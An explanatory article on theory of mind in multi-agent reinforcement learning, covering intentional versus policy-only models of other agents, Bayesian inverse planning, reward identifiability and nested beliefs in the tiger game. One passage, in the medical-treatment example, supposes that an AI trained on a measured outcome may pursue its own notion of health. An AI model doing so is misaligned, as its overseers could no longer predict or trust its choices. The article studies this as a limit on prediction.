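# Theory of mind in multi-agent reinforcement learning: modelling other agents' beliefs and utility functions

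## What it means to model another agent

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several agents learn to act in a shared environment. In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a poker program or a driver. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. When other agents are present, the reward usually depends on their actions too, so each agent has a reason to predict what the others will do.

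People predict what others will do largely by attributing mental states to them. Someone who sees a stranger sprint along a railway platform supposes that the stranger wants to catch a train and believes it is about to leave. This ability is called theory of mind. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines it, for artificial agents, as the ability to reason about the mental states of oneself and others, "including their intentions, beliefs, and preferences".

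It is less clear whether an artificial agent needs to model other agents' minds, since it could instead learn regularities in their behaviour. The question is when a model of behaviour is enough and when the agent has to represent what the other agent wants. This is harder to answer because the other agent is usually making predictions too, including some about the agent that is modelling it.

### Basic terms

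A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations up to the present. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. In reinforcement learning it is usually the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Game theorists call a policy a "strategy" and a reward a "payoff" (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

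An agent's *world model* is its account of how its environment works and what its actions would cause. Its *beliefs* are the probabilities it assigns to states of the world, including facts about other agents. For example, a driver's world model might include the rule that a closed bridge stops traffic, while the driver believes with probability 0.8 that a particular bridge is closed today. In a *Bayesian update*, an agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

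*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as any function that takes in part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or current goal. An *intentional model* contains the other agent's beliefs, its utility function and a rule for choosing actions from them. A *policy-only model* maps the history directly to action probabilities. The distinction comes from *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005), which calls policy-only models "subintentional". Its examples range from a model that assumes every action is equally likely to a finite-state controller, which switches between a few fixed behaviours.

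### The argument for modelling utilities

Suppose a cyclist turns left at the same junction every morning and rides along the river, although the road to the right, which crosses a bridge, is shorter. An observer who has watched her for a month can confidently predict tomorrow's turn without knowing why she makes it. The month's record fits three explanations equally well: she wants the quickest route but believes the bridge is closed, she likes the river, or she turns left out of habit and never reads signs. These explanations lead to different predictions once the town puts up a sign saying the bridge is open. She will now turn right if she wants the quickest route, but will keep turning left if she likes the river or is following a habit. If it is a habit, she might turn left even on a day when the river has flooded the path.

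An agent's action depends on its beliefs, its utility function and its decision rule, which is how it chooses an action given the other two. Past actions show only the combined effect of all three. To predict from them what the agent will do in a new situation, an observer has to know which of the three have changed. For example, if a sign changes a cyclist's beliefs but not her preferences, an observer who knows her preferences can use them to predict her new choice.

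New situations also provide the evidence for distinguishing between hypotheses about an agent. Suppose the observer gives even odds to "wants the quickest route" and "likes the river", and estimates that after the sign goes up, a left turn has probability 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. One more left turn then raises the probability of the river hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.82. The thirty left turns before the sign didn't help distinguish the hypotheses because they were equally likely under both.

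Albrecht and Stone note in their survey that it can be hard to generalise from an agent's observed actions without knowing its preferences. They describe a method that assumes the agent maximises some unknown utility function, estimates that function from the agent's behaviour, and then predicts the actions that would maximise it from the agent's own position. The estimate can be wrong if the assumption is false. If someone walks by a river only out of habit, an observer who assumes she is maximising utility will wrongly infer that she loves rivers. Even when an agent does maximise utility, different combinations of wants and beliefs can explain the same behaviour (see "Food trucks: inferring wants and beliefs from one walk").

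In multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Albrecht and colleagues describe it, an agent usually does not know the others' reward functions and knows its own only through the rewards it receives. It therefore has to estimate the others' reward functions, whereas game theory standardly assumes that every player knows everyone's payoffs.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument experimentally. Simulated pedestrians each walk to one of 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and a set of beliefs about which destinations are open. All the destinations are in fact open, so any belief that one is closed is false. A neural network infers the preferences and beliefs from a pedestrian's past walks, then predicts the destination using only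 those inferences and the current walk. The researchers could therefore change the inferred preferences or beliefs and see how the prediction changed. Halfway through a walk, replacing the inferred preferences with a preference for a single other category raised that category's predicted probability by 34 percentage points on average. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed in the inferred beliefs lowered its predicted probability.

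A network that maps walks directly to destinations has no such entry to overwrite. The structure also improved prediction when pedestrians held combinations of false beliefs absent from training. Halfway through the walk, the structured network predicted the right destination 34% of the time, compared with 28% for a network that had the same training signals but no constraint on what it passed to its final prediction. A serious limitation is that the simulator supplied the true beliefs and preferences as training labels, which no record of real people contains.

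### The other agent is predicting too

The cyclist reaches a bridge wide enough for one as a van comes the other way. The driver will wait if he expects her to ride on, and what he expects depends on what he thinks she wants. Perhaps she is in no hurry today and would gladly stop, but he has seen her race across every morning this week. He waits because he is acting on a mistaken estimate of her wishes. To predict him, she needs to model what he thinks she wants.

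This second step separates predicting an agent from predicting the weather. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on it: other agents form beliefs about an agent in order to predict it, so the agent must include itself in any accurate model of them. The step also repeats. The driver's model of the cyclist may include the cyclist's model of the driver, and so on with no obvious end. Albrecht and Stone list the methods that follow such chains under "recursive reasoning", and note that they require heavy computation and assume the other agent is rational.

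An agent that models itself also departs from the usual picture of an agent as separate from its world. In Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alexei plays a video game and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect, so her own choices are part of it. A *decoupled agent*, like Alexei, treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts, while an *embedded agent*, like Emmy, predicts a world that contains itself and its actions. Most of the standard theory concerns decoupled agents. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is also decoupled (see "AIXI in a world that contains other AIXI agents").

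### The case for predicting behaviour alone

Other agents' beliefs and desires affect an agent only through the actions they lead to. If a cyclist knew for certain that a driver would wait, it would make no difference to her whether he was being kind, was worried about scratching his car, or had misjudged her mood.

Meulemans and colleagues show how to combine a multi-agent environment with the policies of all but one of its agents. The result is the remaining agent's "personal environment", which gives the probability of what that agent will observe next, given its history and its next action. The others' utility functions do not appear in it. An agent that knew the others' complete policies could compute its best response and would gain nothing from also learning what they want. However, a complete policy specifies what an agent would do after every possible history, including those that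 have not yet occurred. The disagreement is therefore about how to fill in the parts of a policy that nobody has yet seen in action, and modelling utilities is one way to do that.

A policy-only model predicts another agent's actions without representing its beliefs or utility function. The most literal version counts how often the agent took each action after each recent history, but the number of histories grows quickly. If the model conditions on the last ten observations and each can take four values, it needs over a million separate tables. A policy-only model can also be a neural network or a decision tree, which extends to unfamiliar cases by their similarity to familiar ones. Researchers often find such models sufficient. Albrecht and colleagues report that reconstructing policies from observed actions is the most common kind of agent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

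In one example, two agents on an 11-by-11 grid have to collect two items, one of which they can lift only together. Some agents counted what their partner had done in each state and chose their best response to those counts, without ever observing the partner's rewards. They reached the optimal joint behaviour faster on average than agents that ignored each other, and faster than a single central learner that controlled both agents.

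Doering and colleagues' results also give this side some support. Removing the belief component from their network changed its accuracy on the standard tests by at most one percentage point. The explicit beliefs therefore added almost nothing to everyday forecasts, but they were useful for predicting what would happen if the beliefs were different. Removing the preference component, along with the past walks it used as input, reduced accuracy considerably.

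Modelling another agent can also do harm if the model is wrong. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) compares an agent that acts on what it infers about its teammates with a passive policy that uses no beliefs about them. In the simplest version of the paper's model, acting on a correct inference gains one unit over the passive policy and acting on a wrong one loses *c* units. Acting on inferences then beats the passive policy only if their accuracy exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% if a mistake loses as much as a success gains and 80% if it loses four times as much. In three test domains, the break-even accuracy did rise with the harm done by a wrong action. This is more an argument against using inferences carelessly than an argument for policy-only models, which can also be wrong. An accuracy threshold can also be too strict. In a task-assignment game, it would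 have rejected modules that in fact helped in 33 of 35 combinations of module and harm.

An agent on a team with a shared reward does not need to infer its teammates' utilities, because they are the same as its own. It still has to predict how its teammates will act. If two agents earn 10 each for choosing the same one of two buttons and nothing otherwise, neither can work out which button to press from the partner's utility function alone.

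In a two-player game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and both know the payoffs, the opponent's utility function is one's own with the sign reversed. A player can then choose the policy with the best worst-case result. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move with probability one third, which yields an expected result of zero against any opponent. This caution can forgo gains against weak opponents. In a simplified soccer game that Albrecht and colleagues discuss, a learner that assumed a worst-case opponent did less well against a flawed hand-built one than a learner that assumed nothing. To exploit such flaws, a player must know how the opponent behaves, but still does not need to model its utility function.

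The last, the cyclist before the sign, is an agent with a fixed policy in familiar situations. If the policy depends only on the current state and every state keeps recurring, the observed frequency of each action in each state converges to the policy.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

Much of the theory uses one game, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the Rand Corporation around 1950. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

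| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better for Row either way, and by symmetry for Column, so both defect and get 1. Both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated.

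A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can switch and go from 3 to 5. The outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because that player does better by defecting. The definition does not explain how agents would reach an equilibrium, and people often do not reach one. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, the two did not settle into constant defection.

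In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, neither player needs any theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. But if Column's payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 2 and all other payoffs stay the same, Column does best by matching Row, earning 3 rather than 2 if Row cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if Row defects. Column must then predict Row's move, and in a first meeting it has no past play to predict from. If Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, it can work out that Row will defect, and so defects too. Row still needs to know nothing about Column, so players in the same game can differ in whether they need to know the other's utility function.

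### When the others are learning

A policy-only model works best when the other agent's policy is fixed, but in multi-agent learning that policy usually changes. Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the environment being *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. If an agent treats the others as part of its environment, that environment stops being stationary as soon as they begin to learn.

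Suppose Row plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against Column, who at first cooperates nine times in ten. Cooperating earns Row 2.7 per round on average. Column then learns that defecting earns it more, and soon cooperates only one time in ten. Cooperating now earns Row 0.3 under the same rules, and the averages Row has collected reflect Column's old policy. Row meanwhile adjusts its own policy, which changes what Column faces, and the two can keep adapting to each other without settling. For this reason, Albrecht and colleagues explain, the conditions that guarantee success for a lone learner are usually not enough when other agents are also learning, and the known guarantees cover only restricted kinds of game.

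A learner that keeps a separate model of the other agent can revise that model without relearning everything else. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi argue that an agent that instead treats others as fixed noise in the environment cannot update its picture of them during repeated encounters. *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes splitting an agent's world model into one part for the physical environment and one for its teammates, though the design is so far conceptual.

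An agent can have a separate model of another agent that is still too simple. In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, each player counts the other's past moves, treats the resulting frequencies as a fixed policy, and plays the best response to it. Albrecht and colleagues trace two such players through rock-paper-scissors. Both open with rock, then play paper three times, then scissors five times, and tie every round. Each player treats the other's policy as fixed even though it keeps changing.

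Before the sixth round, each player has shown one rock, three papers and one scissors. If Row predicts by counting Column's moves, it expects paper and plays scissors. If Row instead knows that Column wants to win and chooses by counting Row's moves, it can infer that Column will expect paper and play scissors, and win with rock. A policy-only model could find the same pattern if its input included Row's past moves as well as Column's, because Column's way of learning is itself a fixed rule from histories to actions, but it would need to observe more rounds first.

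## Food trucks: inferring wants and beliefs from one walk

A graduate student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one is always missing. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

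People who watch this walk tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The rule "people want what they walk towards" could not produce this answer, because that truck appears nowhere in the scene. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) explains such judgements with a model that infers a walker's beliefs and utility function together from his path. The model builds on *inverse planning*, which *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used to infer goals. The observer works out how an agent with a given goal would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions.

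### From wants and beliefs to a walk

The model starts with a planner, which takes a utility function and a set of beliefs and returns a probability for each possible step. The planner solves a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. The student knows where he is but not what is in the hidden spot, so his belief consists of the probabilities that the spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He updates them by Bayes' rule as new parts of the campus come into view. Each step reduces his total utility by 1, and eating at a truck increases it by an amount that depends on the truck.

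Suppose he values Korean food at 50 and Mexican food at 80, would never eat at the Lebanese truck, and loses one point per step. The Korean truck is 5 steps away, the far spot is 12, and going to look and then returning to the Korean truck takes 22. Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 50 − 5 = 45. Going to look is worth 80 − 12 = 68 if the Mexican truck is there and 50 − 22 = 28 if it is not, so looking is the better choice only if he thinks the probability that the Mexican truck is there is above 0.425. If he valued Mexican food at 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.28. An observer who sees him pass the Korean truck therefore learns about his desire and belief in combination. He may want Mexican food very much and half expect to find it, or want it a little less and be more confident.

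People do not always take their best option, so the modelled agent chooses with some noise. The probability of an action *a* is proportional to exp(β*Q*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the expected utility of taking *a* and planning sensibly afterwards. β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. At β = 1, the best-fitting value in the 2011 study, it picks an action worth one unit more than the only alternative 73% of the time, and an action worth five units more 99% of the time. This *softmax* rule lets an observer treat one odd step as a mistake.

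### From a walk to wants and beliefs

The observer runs the planner under many hypotheses. In the 2011 model each truck's utility takes one of seven values from −20 to 100, which makes 343 utility functions, and the model combines these with a grid of possible starting beliefs. For each combination it computes how probable the observed walk would be, then applies Bayes' rule:

Pr(belief, desire | walk) ∝ Pr(walk | belief, desire) × Pr(belief, desire)

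The result is a *joint posterior*, which assigns a probability to each pairing of a belief with a desire. When the student passes the Korean truck, the probability shifts towards pairings in which he wants one of the other two and expects to find it. When he turns back from the Lebanese truck, only a desire for Mexican food explains the detour.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added two unknowns to the list: the state of the world and what the walker sees. If the student goes round the building and does not come back, an observer who cannot see behind it can infer that a truck is parked there and that the student prefers it to the Korean one. The student has no model of the observer (for agents who model each other, see "The two-player tiger game").

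The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller case. A woman comes to a fork where one path leads to a coffee stall and the other to a tea stall, and she turns left. She wants either coffee or tea, and she believes either that coffee is on the left and tea on the right, or the reverse. Before she turns, the four combinations of want and belief are equally likely. With probability 0.9, she takes the path she believes leads to the drink she wants.

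| She wants | She believes coffee is on the | Prior | Probability of turning left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| tea | right | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| coffee | right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| tea | left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A Bayesian update on the left turn gives the posteriors in the last column. The two coffee rows still add up to 0.5, as they did before she turned, so the turn alone is no evidence about what she wants. It is strong evidence that she believes what she wants is on the left. If the observer learns that she believes coffee is on the left, only the first and last rows remain, and the probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Learning instead that she wants coffee would raise the probability that she believes coffee is on the left to 0.9.

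A second left turn under the same conditions would still leave coffee and tea equally likely, just as a month of left turns did not explain the cyclist's route. It helps much more to watch what she does when she arrives. Suppose she finds that the left stall sells tea. Her belief about where the tea is is no longer in doubt, so she will turn back with probability 0.9 if she wants coffee and 0.1 if she wants tea. If she does turn back, the probability that she wants coffee becomes 0.9, and the probability that she had expected coffee on the left becomes 0.82. Similarly, in the food-truck walk, once the student has seen the far spot, his next move is evidence of what he wants, which in turn is evidence of what he believed when he set out.

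### How closely the model matched people

In the 2011 experiment, 16 people watched animated walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he initially thought was in the hidden spot. The 78 animations varied his starting point, his path, the shape of the building and whether a second truck was present. Many participants found the animations that stopped midway confusing, so Baker and colleagues analysed only the 54 that ran to the end. The 2017 analysis, also with 16 people, kept the unfinished walks and covered 73 scenarios, leaving out five that made no sense for a rational walker.

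Both studies compared the full model with simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Walker knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walker never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
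| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes the walker knows where every truck is cannot explain a search for an absent one, and its errors about beliefs also distort its estimates of desires. A competing model uses only motion cues and has no planner. It converts movement towards or away from each truck directly into ratings, using ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, and it predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model. This weakens the case that people must reason through a planner to attribute beliefs, although the cue model's predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation inside each.

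The high correlations for desires also come largely from differences between broad types of scenario. The 73 scenarios belong to seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and returns". Within a type, people's ratings of desires hardly varied, and the full model's predictions had almost no relation to them. Ratings of beliefs varied more within types, and the model captured some of that variation.

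A second experiment in 2017 distinguished the full model from the motion-cue model more clearly. Participants knew that a walker preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They could not see the carts and had to infer from his path which cart stood in each of three places. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, while the motion-cue model's was only 0.61, even with 48 newly fitted weights.

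In both studies the model matched people's inferences about desires better than their inferences about beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because movements show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, reaching for a glass shows that a person wants it, but doesn't show as directly what she believes is in it. Inverse planning has since matched people's inferences about costs, habits and intelligence too, according to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*.

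### When the utility is known and the world model is not

The animated students had no real desires or beliefs, so these correlations measure agreement with human observers, not how often such inferences are right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can learn in principle. They assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions and utility, and that only its world model is hidden.

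In this example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects the outcome. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works in its usual patients. Doctors now want to use it for people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two world models the AI might have, with 1 standing for a good outcome. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe.

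| Patient type | Natural level | Usual outcome (A, B) | Level fixed at 1, first model (A, B) | Level fixed at 1, second model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit the usual data perfectly. They differ only in what would happen to patients of types 2, 3 and 5, who naturally have level 0, if they had level 1. An AI with the first model will choose B for people on the second drug, and an AI with the second model will choose A. An observer with unlimited records of the AI's past decisions, who also knew exactly what it wants, could still be unable to predict its choice. At the fork, knowing that the woman wanted coffee was enough to infer her belief because she had acted on that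 belief, whereas the AI has never had to act on its beliefs about these patients at level 1.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new setting if at least one decision is inferior under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Their test compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. If the observer knows nothing more about the patient, it reduces to a short inequality. The AI will not choose A if

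Pr(level 1 and good outcome, under B) > Pr(level 1 and good outcome, under A) + Pr(level 0, under A)

The last term is there because the data leave open the possibility that A helps every patient who naturally has level 0. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out A. With the treatments swapped, the comparison is 0.2 against 1.0, so the observer cannot rule out B either. Suppose instead that 90% of patients naturally had level 1, and that 70% of all patients both had level 1 and did well under B, against 30% under A. The comparison would then be 0.7 against 0.4, and the observer could rule out A. The theorem is exact because whenever the inequality fails, some world model that fits the data makes A at least as good as B.

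Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible world models. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer knows nothing about the change, past behaviour cannot rule out any decision. The assumption that the observer sees the true utility also matters, because an AI trained to improve a measured outcome may pursue its own notion of health instead. If that notion is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the observer can still put a bound on how strongly the AI might prefer one treatment, though a looser one. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, it cannot bound that preference at all.

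An observer cannot infer some beliefs from behaviour, however much of it they see. For example, no record of the AI's decisions can rule out that it believes a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different social group.

### What identifies rewards and beliefs

Economists face the same problem when they predict how people will respond to untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews their methods together with *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. In one example, Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records showed little about how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Researchers inferred buyers' preferences under the old tax and then computed what people with those preferences would do under different taxes.

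Both fields commonly use the softmax rule, under which the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. A commuter who takes the train 73% of the time and the bus 27% of the time values the train one unit more, but the values could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Each value combines an immediate reward with what she expects to follow, so she may favour the train because she likes trains or because she expects the bus to be late. Rawat and Rust count 10 free numbers in a policy for ten situations and two actions, and 211 in the rewards, beliefs about consequences and discount factor behind it.

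Rewards remain ambiguous even if the observer knows all of the person's beliefs. Suppose a man crosses a bridge to a café, where the only thing to do is drink coffee, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much as one now. He may get 10 from the coffee and nothing from the crossing, which makes setting out worth 9. He may equally get 9 from the crossing and nothing from the coffee. Both reward functions give the same values at home, and so the same choice probabilities. If the café closes, the first man stays at home and the second still crosses the bridge. In general, for any function *h* of the situation, the reward function

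*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected *h* of the next situation) − *h*(*s*)

leads to the same behaviour as *r*, where β is now the discount factor. In the example *h* is 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The equivalence holds only while actions keep their old consequences.

An observer can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function only restates the policy, so it does not help the observer predict what the person would do if circumstances changed. Attributing a utility function to someone therefore improves predictions only if the observer has some reason to think it is the right one. A preference for simple explanations does not provide that reason (see "Inferring a utility function with a simplicity prior").

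Knowing a person's beliefs helps an observer infer what they want. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. At the fork, this would mean assuming that the woman knows where the coffee is. If the coffee is on the left but she turns left thinking it is on the right, an observer who makes this assumption will be 90% sure that she wants coffee, when she was probably looking for tea. Even if her beliefs are correct, the observer needs more information to determine the rewards, such as the known reward of one action in each situation. One study of people reading serialised fiction set the reward for quitting to zero. If the reward assumed to be known is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but predict behaviour in new situations badly.

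Knowing an agent's rewards makes it easier to infer its beliefs. A tennis server wants to win the game, so researchers could treat a win as worth 1 and a loss as worth 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they used where professionals aimed their serves to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

The third kind of help is observing the agent in a new environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing an agent in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different consequences is enough to identify its rewards, up to an added constant that doesn't affect its choices. The proof assumes that both the observer and the agent know those consequences. The closed café is such an environment, because the two men behave differently there.

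Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to copy demonstrations of walking, then disabled two of its legs. A version trained on a reward that depended on how its body had originally moved failed completely. Another version learned to crawl, using a goal inferred by a method designed to separate the goal from the mechanics of the body. The method is guaranteed to do this only if actions have no random effects and rewards depend only on the situation reached. However, an observer does not always need to identify the exact reward function, because some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Another approach is to train a neural network on many agents and let it learn which explanations are common (see "A neural network that learns to predict unfamiliar agents").

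### Agents who care about each other

Among several agents, one agent's reward may include the others' welfare. A cook who always passes plates to her colleague may enjoy passing plates, or she may do it because he likes receiving them. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such an agent's total reward as

*R* = own reward + λ × (average of the others' own rewards)

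The number λ is the agent's level of altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0, an agent with λ = 1 gives the others' average welfare as much weight as its own, and a spiteful agent has a negative λ.

An observer who watches only one group cannot recover the agents' rewards, even if they know every agent's λ, for the same reason as in the café example. Watching the agents in different groups can remove the ambiguity. If the cook keeps passing plates after moving to a shift with someone who dislikes receiving them, she probably enjoys passing them for its own sake. A new partner also changes what her actions lead to, as a new environment would. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. If there is one more agent than the game has places,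 three groups can be enough.

They tested this in random three-player games, scaling the error so that random guessing would average 1. With the same total amount of data, their main method's error in estimating altruism fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with several. The error of a second method, which assumes that the agents play an equilibrium with softmax noise, fell only from 0.059 to 0.040, so how much extra groups help in practice depends on the method.

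In a simulated kitchen, researchers inferred the rewards of three slightly spiteful chefs and used them to build AI partners with chosen levels of altruism. Partners built from several groups' data affected the chefs' welfare almost exactly as intended. With an existing method that used data from only one group, raising the intended altruism did not help the human-style partner and sometimes made it worse off. The theory assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone, which is doubtful for real colleagues.

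Researchers who study animals can rarely rearrange groups or run new trials, so *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers each animal's rewards from a fixed set of recordings. The method estimates the long-term results of each action an animal could take, averaged over what that animal expects the others to do, and then finds the preferences that make the observed actions look better than the alternatives. In recordings of animals foraging together, it inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, based on where they were and how they interacted.

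Zhang and colleagues aim only for rewards compatible with the recordings, since the true rewards can't be identified without further assumptions. They also assume that each animal's expectations match how the others behaved. So if a follower stayed back because it wrongly expected the leader to turn round, the method would attribute the follower's choice to what it wanted, not to its mistaken expectation.

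## The two-player tiger game: planning with nested models of the other player

An agent that acts among others has to use its guesses about their beliefs and wants to plan its own actions, unlike the observer in the food-truck example, who only watches a student who takes no account of being watched. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced the *interactive POMDP*, in which the planner treats another agent's beliefs and reward function as hidden facts about the world, like the truck behind the building. The planner estimates them from what it observes and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They use a game about a tiger as their running example.

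### One player

A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. On each turn the player can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the correct side 85% of the time. The only hidden fact is the tiger's position, so this is an ordinary POMDP, and the player's belief is a single number, the probability *p* that the tiger is on the left.

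With one turn left, opening the right door is worth

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100

Listening is worth −1, because the player has no later turn in which to use what it hears. Opening the right door is therefore better than listening when *p* is above 0.9, and opening the left door is better when *p* is below 0.1. For a player who starts at 0.5, one growl from the left raises *p* to 0.85, but opening the right door would then be worth −6.5, so listening is still better. A second growl from the left raises *p* to 0.97, and opening the right door is then worth 6.7.

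### Two players

Now Iris and Jon play side by side. Each has the same payoffs as before, and neither gains or loses directly from what the other does. But whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door before the next turn, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. A player who is listening may also hear the other open a door. For example, when Iris listens, she hears a creak from the correct side with probability 0.9 if Jon opens a door, and no creak with probability 0.9 if he listens too.

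To judge how useful an earlier growl still is for locating the tiger, Iris has to predict whether Jon will open a door. That depends on how sure he is of the tiger's position and how much he minds meeting it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a complete description of Jon as a rational agent his *type*. It consists of his belief and his *frame*, which contains everything else that determines his choices: his possible actions and observations, his account of how actions change the world, the accuracy of his hearing, his reward function, and his optimality criterion, such as the number of turns he plans for.

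A type is an intentional model, and Iris can use it to calculate what Jon will do. She can also consider subintentional models, such as "he opens the left door every third turn", which leave out what he believes and wants. An *interactive state* pairs the tiger's position with a model of Jon, and Iris's belief is a probability distribution over such pairs.

The framework assumes that Iris can neither observe Jon's model nor change it directly. She can influence his beliefs only through something he observes, such as a creaking door.

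### One update, step by step

Suppose Iris knows Jon's frame and knows that he has no idea where the tiger is. She has no idea either. She listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak.

She first predicts what Jon did. Someone who gives each door a probability of 0.5 does best by listening, so she is certain that he listened. Next she works out what he now believes. He has heard a growl from the left or the right, so his probability for "left" is now 0.85 or 0.15, and which is more likely depends on where the tiger is. Finally she accounts for what she heard. If both players listened, a left growl without a creak has probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 when the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 when it is on the right. She multiplies her probabilities by these values and rescales the results to sum to 1.

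| Tiger | Jon's probability for "left" | Before her own observation | Probability of what she heard | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

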